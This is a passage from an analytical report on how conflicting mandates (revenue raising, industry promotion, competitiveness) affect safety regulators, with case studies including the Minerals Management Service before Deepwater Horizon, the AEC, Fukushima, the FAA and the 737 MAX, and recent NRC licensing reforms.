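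Uncertainty was a poor reason for the EPA to publish no figure, since even the lowest estimate of the 2012 rule's benefits was almost four times its cost. The agency could have published a range, as it did for arsenic. It could fairly argue that counting soot lets it justify almost any rule on power stations, whatever the rule is meant to control. But that is a reason to regulate soot directly, and the EPA was trying to weaken its soot limit at the time.

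Presidential orders require agencies to estimate costs and benefits, but they don't give outsiders a right to sue over an agency's method. Opponents must challenge a particular rule and persuade a court that the agency's reasoning was arbitrary or that the rule violated a statute. They have a better chance where the statute requires the agency to compare costs and benefits, as the Safe Drinking Water Act does.

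The EPA went further in February 2026, when it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the basis for its limits on emissions from cars. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to address global climate change. Environmental groups challenged the repeal in court, and they point to a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that the act covers greenhouse gases.

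### How far a legal ranking protects a goal

The EPA's soot limit is the clearest test of whether a legal ranking of goals holds up against political direction, because the agency's own leaders wanted to abandon the limit. In 2025 the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit, arguing that its previous leaders had exceeded their authority and should have considered the cost to businesses. The court unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). It also rejected a claim by industry groups and Republican-led states that concern for environmental justice had tainted the rule (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

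No equivalent rule protects any single use of the national forests. A president who wants more timber can order it, as long as the agency respects the minimum protections in other laws and has enough staff to carry out the order. The EPA's leaders could also change how the agency calculates the dollar value of health benefits without asking Congress or a court, because the Clean Air Act does not prescribe a method.

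Delay can undermine even a goal that the law puts first. A stricter soot limit cleans little air until the EPA identifies the areas that violate it, because only then must states plan how to meet it. The EPA missed its February 2026 deadline for identifying those areas. In July, a second court ordered it to do so by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The legal priority of health over cost had protected the limit itself, but the court could order the EPA to identify the areas only because Congress had also set a deadline.

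## What happens to safety when the same body raises revenue?

The Forest Service kept part of its income from timber sales, which gave it a financial reason to favour logging. Some safety regulators also raise money from the people or companies they police. The effect on safety depends partly on where the money goes and partly on whether strict enforcement raises or lowers revenue.

### Four kinds of financial interest

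A body has the most direct interest in raising revenue when it keeps what it collects. Many US police departments keep a share of the cash and cars they seize in drug cases. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2018) cites several studies which found that police make more drug arrests when they can keep more of the proceeds.

If the money goes to the treasury, the body gains nothing directly, but the politicians who set its budget and choose its leaders may still press it to collect more. In US cities, for example, traffic fines usually go into the city's general budget, and the city's politicians or their city manager appoint the police chief.

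Other regulators charge an industry for the cost of overseeing it. If every company must pay the fee whatever the regulator decides, the regulator has little reason to be lenient. The risk of leniency is greater if companies can take their fees elsewhere, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it switched from one federal bank regulator to another. Fees can also come with deadlines, as they do for drug reviews, and staff may then rush their work.

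A government that owns a stake in a business, or takes a share of its output as a royalty, earns more when the business produces more. Suppose an offshore platform produces 50,000 barrels of oil a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the royalty is 12.5 percent. An inspector who shuts the platform for ten days delays $5 million in royalties. A fine of $30,000 a day would bring in only $300,000 over the same period. The government can collect the royalties later because the oil is still in the ground, but that doesn't help a politician who has to balance this year's budget.

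Strict enforcement on the platform therefore costs the government money. A traffic officer is in the opposite position, because each ticket raises money and an afternoon spent investigating a burglary raises none. A regulator that earns money by granting permission is in much the same position as the platform inspector, as when the US government takes a share of the revenue from AI chips it allows companies to export.

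### The Minerals Management Service before 2010

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to improve the collection of oil and gas royalties. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected them so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The new agency took over royalty collection for federal and tribal land, leased the seabed to oil companies, and regulated the safety of their drilling. Its mission statement, as given in *Case Study* (Mulligan, 2011), mentions revenue and fair value but not safety.

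In its last years, the agency collected roughly $13 billion a year on average, with a record $23 billion in fiscal 2008. Most of this went to the Treasury, and states and tribes received a share. The agency kept only part of the rent that companies paid on leases not yet producing.

The regulator's spending on safety did not keep up with the industry. After inflation, its budget was about the same in 2009 as in 1990, while oil production in the Gulf of Mexico roughly doubled and the share from deep water, where wells are harder to control, rose from 4 percent to more than 80 percent. About 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. They made far fewer unannounced inspections than in earlier years, and the agency had last analyzed accident data in 2000.

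On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also found federal oversight inadequate. It called for a regulator with more technical expertise and more independence from politics.

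The commission partly blamed the agency's design, which it said created "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" in tension with the agency's safety duties, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The legal scholar Weaver recounts that the commission also compared offshore workers' deaths per hour worked from 2004 to 2009. The rate was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, and the commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. But the comparison does not single out revenue as the reason, because Norway's government owned most of the country's biggest oil company and so had an even larger financial interest in drilling.

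A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had already decided to break up the agency because of what he called its conflicting missions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) describes a seminar at which Carrigan asked whether the spill would have been less likely if the agency had not collected revenue.

### Carrigan's case that revenue was not the main cause

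Carrigan argues that most commentators put too much of the blame on revenue collection. The Geological Survey's scientific regional offices had neglected royalties, so the new agency's founders put revenue work in a separate division near Denver. Most of the offshore division's staff worked along the Gulf. The table shows the percentage of each type of employee who worked in the two states in September 2008.

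| Type of employee | Colorado | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and budget | 56.3 | 0.4 |
| Business and industry | 73.5 | 3.7 |
| Engineering and investigation | 4.9 | 69.3 |
| Biological, physical and social sciences | 4.0 | 62.5 |

The two divisions cooperated badly. GAO found in 2008 that when companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the people who checked royalties. If the offshore staff had been relaxing safety rules to raise revenue, they would probably have taken more care with the figures that determined it.

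This is good evidence about inspectors, but Carrigan accepts that it is weaker evidence about the senior officials responsible for both divisions. It also leaves out lease sales. Companies pay large sums up front for the right to drill, and the staff who sold those rights worked in the same division as the inspectors. Carrigan treats leasing as a way of developing oil and gas, and examines it separately from revenue collection. But leasing also raised billions of dollars, so physical distance did not separate all of the agency's revenue work from safety.

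The agency's scandals fit Carrigan's account fairly well. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees in the revenue division had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The employees worked in a programme that took royalties as oil and gas instead of cash. Some offshore staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had also accepted meals and hunting trips. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and some had known people in the industry all their lives. Such friendships could lead to capture even in an agency that collected no revenue. The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses had helped cause the blowout.

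#### Hearings and audits

Carrigan shows that Congress and its auditors thought the agency was bad at raising revenue, which would be surprising if it had sacrificed safety for that purpose. From 1986 to 2009, GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue work and only seven about its offshore work. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian told Congress that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had issued five reports on the agency since 1995, mostly about lost royalties.

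Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified, excluding hearings on its budget. A hearing could cover more than one subject.

| Period | Hearings covering offshore regulation | Hearings covering revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 1993 | 21 | 19 |
| 1994 to 1997 | 2 | 9 |
| 1998 to 2009 | 0 | 16 |

The hearings and reports suggest that the agency was poor at collecting revenue, but they don't show that it was good at safety. Congress could also have held many hearings on royalties and few on safety because its members cared mainly about money. An official who noticed that the agency got into trouble over royalties would have had good reason to put revenue first.

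Congress may also have thought that offshore drilling had become safe. Offshore operations spilled about 10,000 barrels of oil from 1992 to 1997, compared with almost 380,000 from 1965 to 1970. Carrigan warns that a good safety record can hide the risk of a rare disaster.

#### Budgets

After inflation, the offshore division's budget fell by 38 percent in the 15 years to 1997, and its regulatory programme's budget fell by 24 percent. The division's staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue division grew from 466 employees to 691. Criticism seems to have helped the revenue division's budget. When the revenue division's problems brought the agency before the main House oversight committee, that division's budget grew by an average of about $9.4 million a year more than the offshore division's in that year and the next. At other times, the two divisions' budget growth did not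 differ significantly.

Carrigan concludes that the divisions competed for money rather than working together to raise revenue. But this competition is also a form of crowding out, with Congress making the choice instead of the agency. Congress's interest in royalties may have left the agency with fewer inspectors, even if the inspectors themselves never thought about royalties.

His statistical analysis of 27 annual budgets gives some support to this reading. Before 1997, each additional dollar for the revenue division coincided with about $2.10 less for the offshore division. If Congress had only moved money from one to the other, the figure would have been close to $1, so something else must have contributed to the decline. One possible cause is the drilling bans of the early 1990s, which led the agency to close its Atlantic office.

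In 1997 Congress let the agency spend part of its rental income on its main offshore programmes. Congress fixed the amount in advance, so the agency could not increase its budget by approving more drilling. In fiscal 1998 it expected to send the Treasury $27 million of the additional rent that it could not spend. Over the 12 years after the change, the offshore budget grew by 34 percent and the regulatory programme by 28 percent. Keeping some revenue therefore probably did more to fund safety work than to discourage it.

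#### The politics of drilling

Carrigan attributes lax oversight to demand for more oil from presidents, Congress and much of the public. In 1995 Congress suspended royalties on many new deepwater leases until they had produced large amounts of oil and gas. The average depth of water at the Gulf's producing oil wells increased by less than 4 feet a month in the five years before that law and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after it. A 2006 law required the agency to offer another 8.3 million acres for lease. In a 1991 Gallup poll, Americans favored putting environmental protection ahead of economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 slightly more of them put growth first.

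The 1995 law is strong evidence for Carrigan's view, because a Congress that wanted royalties above all would not have given them up to encourage drilling. But the law's supporters could have hoped to recover the money through higher payments for leases, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998.

The agency's budget followed the same priorities. Between 1996 and 2009, the regulatory programme grew by 2.3 percent a year after inflation, while the programmes for leasing and for finding new areas to drill each grew by 3.7 percent a year.

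The demand for oil is hard to separate from the demand for revenue. Congress considered abolishing the agency in the mid-1990s, and according to the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book on the subject, bringing in money for Congress helped to secure the agency's future. Its leaders could therefore have favoured drilling both because politicians wanted oil and because the income protected their jobs.

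Carrigan does not rule out that conflicting goals contributed to the disaster. His evidence makes it unlikely that royalty collection made individual inspectors lenient. It is much less conclusive about lease sales, senior officials and the budget, and he had no similar agency without revenue duties to use as a comparison.

### Fines and police work

US police departments allow a wider comparison, because thousands of cities do roughly the same police work but rely on fines to different degrees. About 80 percent of cities with their own police or courts get some revenue from fines, fees and seized property, and about 6 percent get more than a tenth of their revenue this way.

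The best-known case is Ferguson, Missouri. The US Justice Department investigated the city's police after an officer shot Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in August 2014. In 2015 the department concluded that the city's need for money had shaped how its police worked. In 2010 the finance director warned the police chief that it would be hard to raise collections the next year "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly". When the chief reported that the city court's revenue for 2012 had passed $2 million, the city manager replied, "Awesome! Thanks!" Supervisors judged officers largely by how many citations they issued. The city expected fines and fees to provide about 23 percent of its general revenue in fiscal 2015.

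These letters show officials' motives more directly than statistics could. But the Justice Department picked Ferguson because of complaints about its police, so the city may not be typical. The investigators also didn't measure whether officers solved fewer crimes because they were writing tickets.

Goldstein and colleagues tried to measure this in 5,935 cities and towns, using data for 2007 and 2012. They looked at the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes for which police charge or otherwise identify a suspect. Fines, fees and seized property made up about 2 percent of the revenue these places raised themselves.

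They compared cities in the same county, after allowing for differences in crime, police budgets, population and income. They also compared cities with longer and shorter commutes. People who drive further to work give the police more chances to issue tickets, but their longer drives should not otherwise affect how many crimes the police solve. If clearance rates are lower where commutes are longer, fines may be the reason. The table shows the estimated change in the clearance rate, in percentage points, when fines rise by one percentage point of a city's revenue.

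| Crimes and cities | Same-county comparison | Commuting-time comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, all cities | −0.18 | −6.1 |
| Violent crime, smaller cities | −0.23 | −4.8 |
| Violent crime, larger cities | −0.20 (not significant) | −7.8 (not significant) |
| Property crime, all cities | −0.01 (not significant) | −8.4 |

The two methods give very different estimates. For a city that gets 10 percent of its revenue from fines instead of the average 2 percent, the same-county comparison implies a clearance rate for violent crime about 1.5 percentage points lower, while the commuting comparison implies one 49 points lower. Goldstein and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the commuting comparison captures only cities that collect more fines because of long commutes, but an effect of 49 points is still hard to believe.

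Long commutes might reduce clearance rates in other ways, for example by leaving fewer people at home to witness crimes. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this and found that commuting time was unrelated to earlier clearance rates. This makes other causes less likely, but it is also puzzling, because if fines lower clearance rates, they should have done so in those earlier years too, unless cities had only recently begun to rely on them.

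The smaller estimate is more plausible, but causation could also run the other way. Police who solve few crimes may drive residents away and lower property values, which would leave the city more dependent on fines. Goldstein and colleagues had only two years of data, so they could not reliably follow changes within the same city.

The paper attributes the effect on violent crime entirely to cities with no more than 28,010 people. Departments there average 20 officers, who often handle both traffic and investigations, while departments in larger cities average 248 officers and have specialized units. This explanation is plausible, but the table does not establish it, because the estimates for larger cities are about as big. Those estimates are less certain, partly because there are fewer such cities, but larger departments may have the same problem.

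It is also unclear how fines would reduce the number of crimes solved. Goldstein and colleagues think officers spend time on tickets instead of investigations, but had no records of how officers spent their time. Aggressive ticketing could also make residents less willing to help the police. Other research supports the idea that money affects what police do. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of work with data from 2002 to 2012, police make more arrests for offences that bring in fines or property when their local government is short of money.

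### When revenue displaces safety

Officials may be too lenient when strict enforcement reduces revenue, as when an inspector shuts down an oil platform. If enforcement raises revenue, they may instead neglect safety work that earns nothing. Fines can still improve safety when the violations that bring in money are also the dangerous ones. *Policing for Profit* presents a model of traffic policing in which officers may work harder if their town keeps more of the fines, and people then drive more safely. The number of tickets could rise or fall, because officers enforce more but drivers commit fewer violations.

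Whether an agency keeps the money it raises seems to matter less for safety than whether its people are judged by how much they raise. Fines in Ferguson paid for the city as a whole, but officers wrote tickets because their superiors rewarded them for it. The Minerals Management Service kept some of its rental income, but it could not get more by being lenient. An agency that receives a fixed levy therefore probably protects safety better than one that sends all its revenue to the treasury but whose head must answer for the yearly total.

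Keeping revenue staff apart from safety staff can protect individual inspections from this pressure, but it does not stop an overseer from moving money toward the work that produces revenue. The Minerals Management Service's regulatory programme lost 22 percent of its staff between 1983 and 1996, although its inspectors had almost nothing to do with collecting royalties.

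## What happens to safety when the same body promotes the industry?

A regulator that raises no money from an industry may still hesitate to restrain it if part of its job is to help that industry grow. Governments have often given both jobs to one body when a technology was new, because the officials who knew enough to regulate it were also developing it. Nuclear power and aviation are the best-documented cases. Legislators eventually removed the promotional role from the safety regulators in both industries, but the United States has recently begun to give part of it back to its nuclear regulator.

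### The US Atomic Energy Commission

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private companies build nuclear power stations. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage this new industry and to keep it safe. The present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes the act's aims in *Governing Legislation*. They include a higher standard of living and stronger "free competition in private enterprise".

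The AEC shared the cost of early reactors with utilities, and in 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, considers it a fundamental flaw that the AEC was designed to both promote and regulate the industry.

The two duties conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor called Fermi 1 about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that it could settle the safety questions before the reactor started up. Congress responded by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports.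 In 1966, three years after Fermi 1 started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no one was injured.

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering many more reactors, and much larger ones, and the NRC recounts that reactor safety became the subject of bitter public debate. One dispute concerned the emergency systems that flood a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In tests on a small model in Idaho, most of the water escaped through the break without cooling the core. The AEC issued interim standards in June 1971 and went on licensing reactors, although it could have stopped until it understood the test results.

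Opponents challenged those standards, and some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists testified that they were too optimistic. After a public hearing from January 1972 to July 1973, the AEC adopted stricter standards. Larger tests later in the decade suggested that the cooling systems worked better than expected, so the AEC's optimism was at least partly justified. But the AEC did not have those results in 1971, and waiting for them would have held back the industry it was supposed to encourage.

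Congress split the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over promotion. Carrigan traces the split to years of complaints that the AEC's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one, though no such disaster had yet happened.

Congress had meant the new commission to focus solely on regulation, according to the NRC's summary of its own history. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants and that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, so some of the staff's old habits carried over despite the new law.

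### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, had no duty to promote nuclear power. But it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which did promote it, and staff rotated between the agency and the rest of the ministry. Some agency officials also promoted nuclear power themselves. A 2011 inquiry confirmed that they had asked power companies to fill public meetings about nuclear projects with the companies' own employees.

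In 2006, after Japan revised its earthquake guidelines, the agency told power companies to check their existing plants against them. By then, both the agency and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) knew that a tsunami that flooded the grounds of the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of nearly 16 metres was possible, far above the roughly 6 metres it had planned for. TEPCO put off its final report on the checks until 2016, and the agency did not force it to act sooner. TEPCO told the agency about the 16-metre estimate on March 7, 2011.

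Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament interviewed 1,167 people and concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators lacked independence from the industry ministry, but also that they knew less about the plants than the companies did and often deferred to them. The second problem might have arisen in any ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government from outside that ministry, had also been lenient, telling designers in its guidelines that they need not plan for a long loss of power.

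The parliamentary commission warned that changing names and replacing people would not be enough. In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, which cannot direct its decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

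The new regulator has been much stricter. It made companies upgrade existing plants before restarting them, and only 14 of the country's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. That year it rejected an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. But its independence has limits. In 2023 parliament gave the industry ministry the power to decide how long reactors may operate, although the regulator still judges whether ageing ones are safe. One of the regulator's five commissioners had voted against its plan to accept the change.

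### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an airliner, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds of that type. The FAA refused because it expected the equipment to cost more than it was worth. On May 11, 1996, oxygen generators that a contractor had packed badly caused a fire in such a hold on a ValuJet flight. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB listed the FAA's refusal among the causes, though a regulator with no promotional duty could have made the same calculation.

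In October 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed most references to promoting aviation from its mandate, but kept an instruction to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not expect the FAA to change its organization or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that its duties conflicted.

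The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner. It used to choose these employees itself, but under a system it adopted in 2005, a company such as Boeing selects and manages them, while the FAA decides which parts of the design to review directly. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

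Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient plane from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A false reading from one sensor could trigger it repeatedly. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful without telling the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

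On October 29, 2018, MCAS forced down a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the model keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China and the European Union had.

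In 2020 investigators for the House transportation committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf had perceived undue pressure. They also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection for the plane's rudder cables. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical and advised keeping the delegation system, with improvements.

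### What it means that the FAA failed after 1996

The FAA's failure came more than 20 years after Congress had supposedly ended its conflict of interest, which suggests that the promotional duty was not the main problem. The case is a weak test, since Congress changed the wording without intending to change the agency. But other reasons for leniency would have survived even a thorough reform. Boeing knew far more about its planes than the FAA did. Members of Congress also wanted US manufacturers to keep up with Airbus, and in 2012 and 2018 they passed laws that encouraged more delegation.

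The NRC made a similar decision even though it had no duty to promote the industry. In 2001 its staff suspected that parts of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were cracking, and they drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC instead let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

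The 1996 reform may still have done some good. No crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. But flying also became much safer in other rich countries, so it is hard to give the new mandate much credit. The US record also leaves out the two MAX crashes, which killed passengers of foreign airlines.

### The regulators that inquiries never examine

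Governments usually hold major inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. The investigators can show that a regulator had conflicting duties, but they do not study regulators that had the same conflict and no disaster.

Suppose 60 of 100 safety regulators also promote their industry and 40 do not, and one in ten in each group has a disaster within a decade. Inquiries into six of the ten disasters would find a regulator with conflicting duties, even though those duties had made no difference to the risk. Learning whether promotion increases the risk would require comparing the two groups' disaster rates.

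Disaster inquiries leave out cases like France, where the nuclear safety office answered to the industry ministry from 1973 to 2006, for part of that time jointly with other ministries. The country built more than 50 reactors during those years and had no accident comparable to Fukushima. The AEC also licensed commercial reactors for two decades without an accident that killed a member of the public. But a long run without a disaster is weak evidence of good safety work.

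Inquiries are much better at revealing how a conflict affected a particular decision, because investigators can obtain private messages and question officials. This is why the evidence that NRC managers worried about the owner's costs at Davis-Besse is valuable, and investigators found it without a disaster having happened first. Carrigan cautions that reforms after a disaster show that policymakers blamed the agency's structure, or at least thought reorganizing it would calm public anger, but not that they were right.

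### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new purpose

The NRC is now moving in the opposite direction from the reforms of 1974, 1996 and 2012. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement to commit it to regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In the statement it adopted in January 2025, the NRC still begins with public health and safety, but says it protects them by "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology. The new mandate is weaker than the AEC's duty to encourage the industry, since a regulator can work efficiently and still refuse unsafe designs.

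President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on May 23, 2025. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep operating. He also told the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power along with safety. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

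The order also required a complete revision of the NRC's regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page licensing proposal from the summer. A proposal reported in September would apply to both existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rules, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

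The first major change to the reactor rules became final in October 2026 (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*). It lets companies support an application with safety findings that the Energy Department or the War Department made about a demonstration reactor. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974, but the NRC may come to rely on the judgement of the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. The rule is milder than the order, which said the NRC should look only at new risks. The NRC says the final rule requires applicants to explain how the earlier findings meet its requirements and to address any differences in design, site or hazards.

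Two other rules affect outside scrutiny. One, from late October, is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reports. The other narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC overruled in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will now concentrate on matters important to safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change, and a new type of reactor like Fermi 1 would presumably still get a review. The greater risk is that the NRC will wrongly treat a design as familiar enough to skip it.

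The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, or roughly one in six. Most of them retired voluntarily. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees and had not used the other two powers.

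### The costs of caution and of deadlines

Supporters of faster licensing argue that the NRC's caution has harmed people as well as companies, because reactors that never open can't replace power stations that burn coal or gas. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. According to the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, electricity prices rose after Japan shut down its nuclear plants, which discouraged people from heating their homes and caused more deaths than the Fukushima accident itself.

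Whether extra caution saves lives depends on what a delayed reactor would have replaced. Suppose another year of review cuts the chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people by 1 percentage point, which saves 50 lives on average. The review does more harm than good if the delay keeps open a coal plant that causes 100 deaths a year, but it is worthwhile if the plant is a gas plant that causes 10.

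Slow licensing only partly explains why the US has built so few reactors. The NRC took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but building them took more than a decade and cost over $30 billion. For smaller companies, though, the review itself can be a serious obstacle. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first small reactor design for NRC approval.

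The NRC has already shown that it can work faster under its old rules. In December 2025 it finished its safety evaluation of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the originally planned 27. An NRC official cited in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) says AI is also shortening reviews. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues conclude in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the current reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warn that further changes need careful targeting to keep the public's confidence.

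A deadline is most dangerous when reviewers find an unexpected problem late. They must then either miss a target that the president can easily check or approve a design they do not fully understand. The nearest statistical evidence comes from medicines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the result using its own data. Nuclear regulators have licensed too few reactors under deadlines for a similar comparison.

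Nieh told Murphy that the NRC would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that Trump's orders have compromised the agency's independence, partly because it must now send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh denies this and says the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions. But Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025, which gives the other commissioners a reason to worry about missing the president's targets.

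The dispute over radiation limits will test how far the NRC is willing to relax its safety rules. Companies must currently keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even when doses are already below the legal maximum. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this principle with fixed thresholds and letting some workers' doses be averaged over several years. Two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, questioned the proposal in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They counted 27 sets of rule changes under the order and asked which inspections the NRC had postponed to work on them. They also asked what decline in safety would make the NRC restore a requirement it had dropped.

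## What happens when a safety body must also serve competition or competitiveness?

Some legislatures ask a safety regulator to serve competition or competitiveness, without going as far as telling it to promote an industry. Competition is rivalry between companies in a market, and competitiveness is the strength of a country's industry against foreign rivals. Each can conflict with safety, and they can conflict with each other.

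In 2024 the mobile companies Vodafone and Three wanted to merge, which would leave Britain with three network operators instead of four. The Competition and Markets Authority first found that many customers would probably pay more. It cleared the merger that December, after the companies promised to invest £11 billion in their network and cap some prices for three years. The Social Market Foundation's *How should regulators balance competition, economic growth and other political priorities?* (2024) treats the case as an example of the tension between these goals. A company with fewer rivals at home may invest more and do better abroad.

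Safety rules can weaken competition because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. Suppose a banking licence costs £10 million a year in staff, reports and legal advice. That is 0.1 percent of a large bank's £10 billion revenue, but 20 percent of a newcomer's £50 million. A regulator that wants more competition has a reason to relax the rules for small companies, although new companies often have the least experience of managing risk.

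Rivals that agree to be careful may also break competition law. The US National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that want to slow development together face a similar objection.

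Competitiveness conflicts with safety when companies can move abroad to escape costly rules. *Competitiveness versus the public interest* (2021), from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, calls it "downgrading" when countries relax their rules to attract mobile capital. It contrasts this with "upgrading", such as improving schools, which can benefit other countries too. Strict rules can also attract business, since depositors and investors may prefer a well-supervised market. The conflict is therefore strongest when a company's risks fall on people other than its customers.

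### Light-touch supervision before 2008

Britain's financial regulators had a competitiveness duty, lost it and later received a stronger one. A law passed in 2000 gave the Financial Services Authority (FSA) four objectives, including confidence in the financial system and consumer protection. In pursuing them, the FSA had to "have regard to" several other factors, including the UK's competitive position and the need to limit harm to competition.

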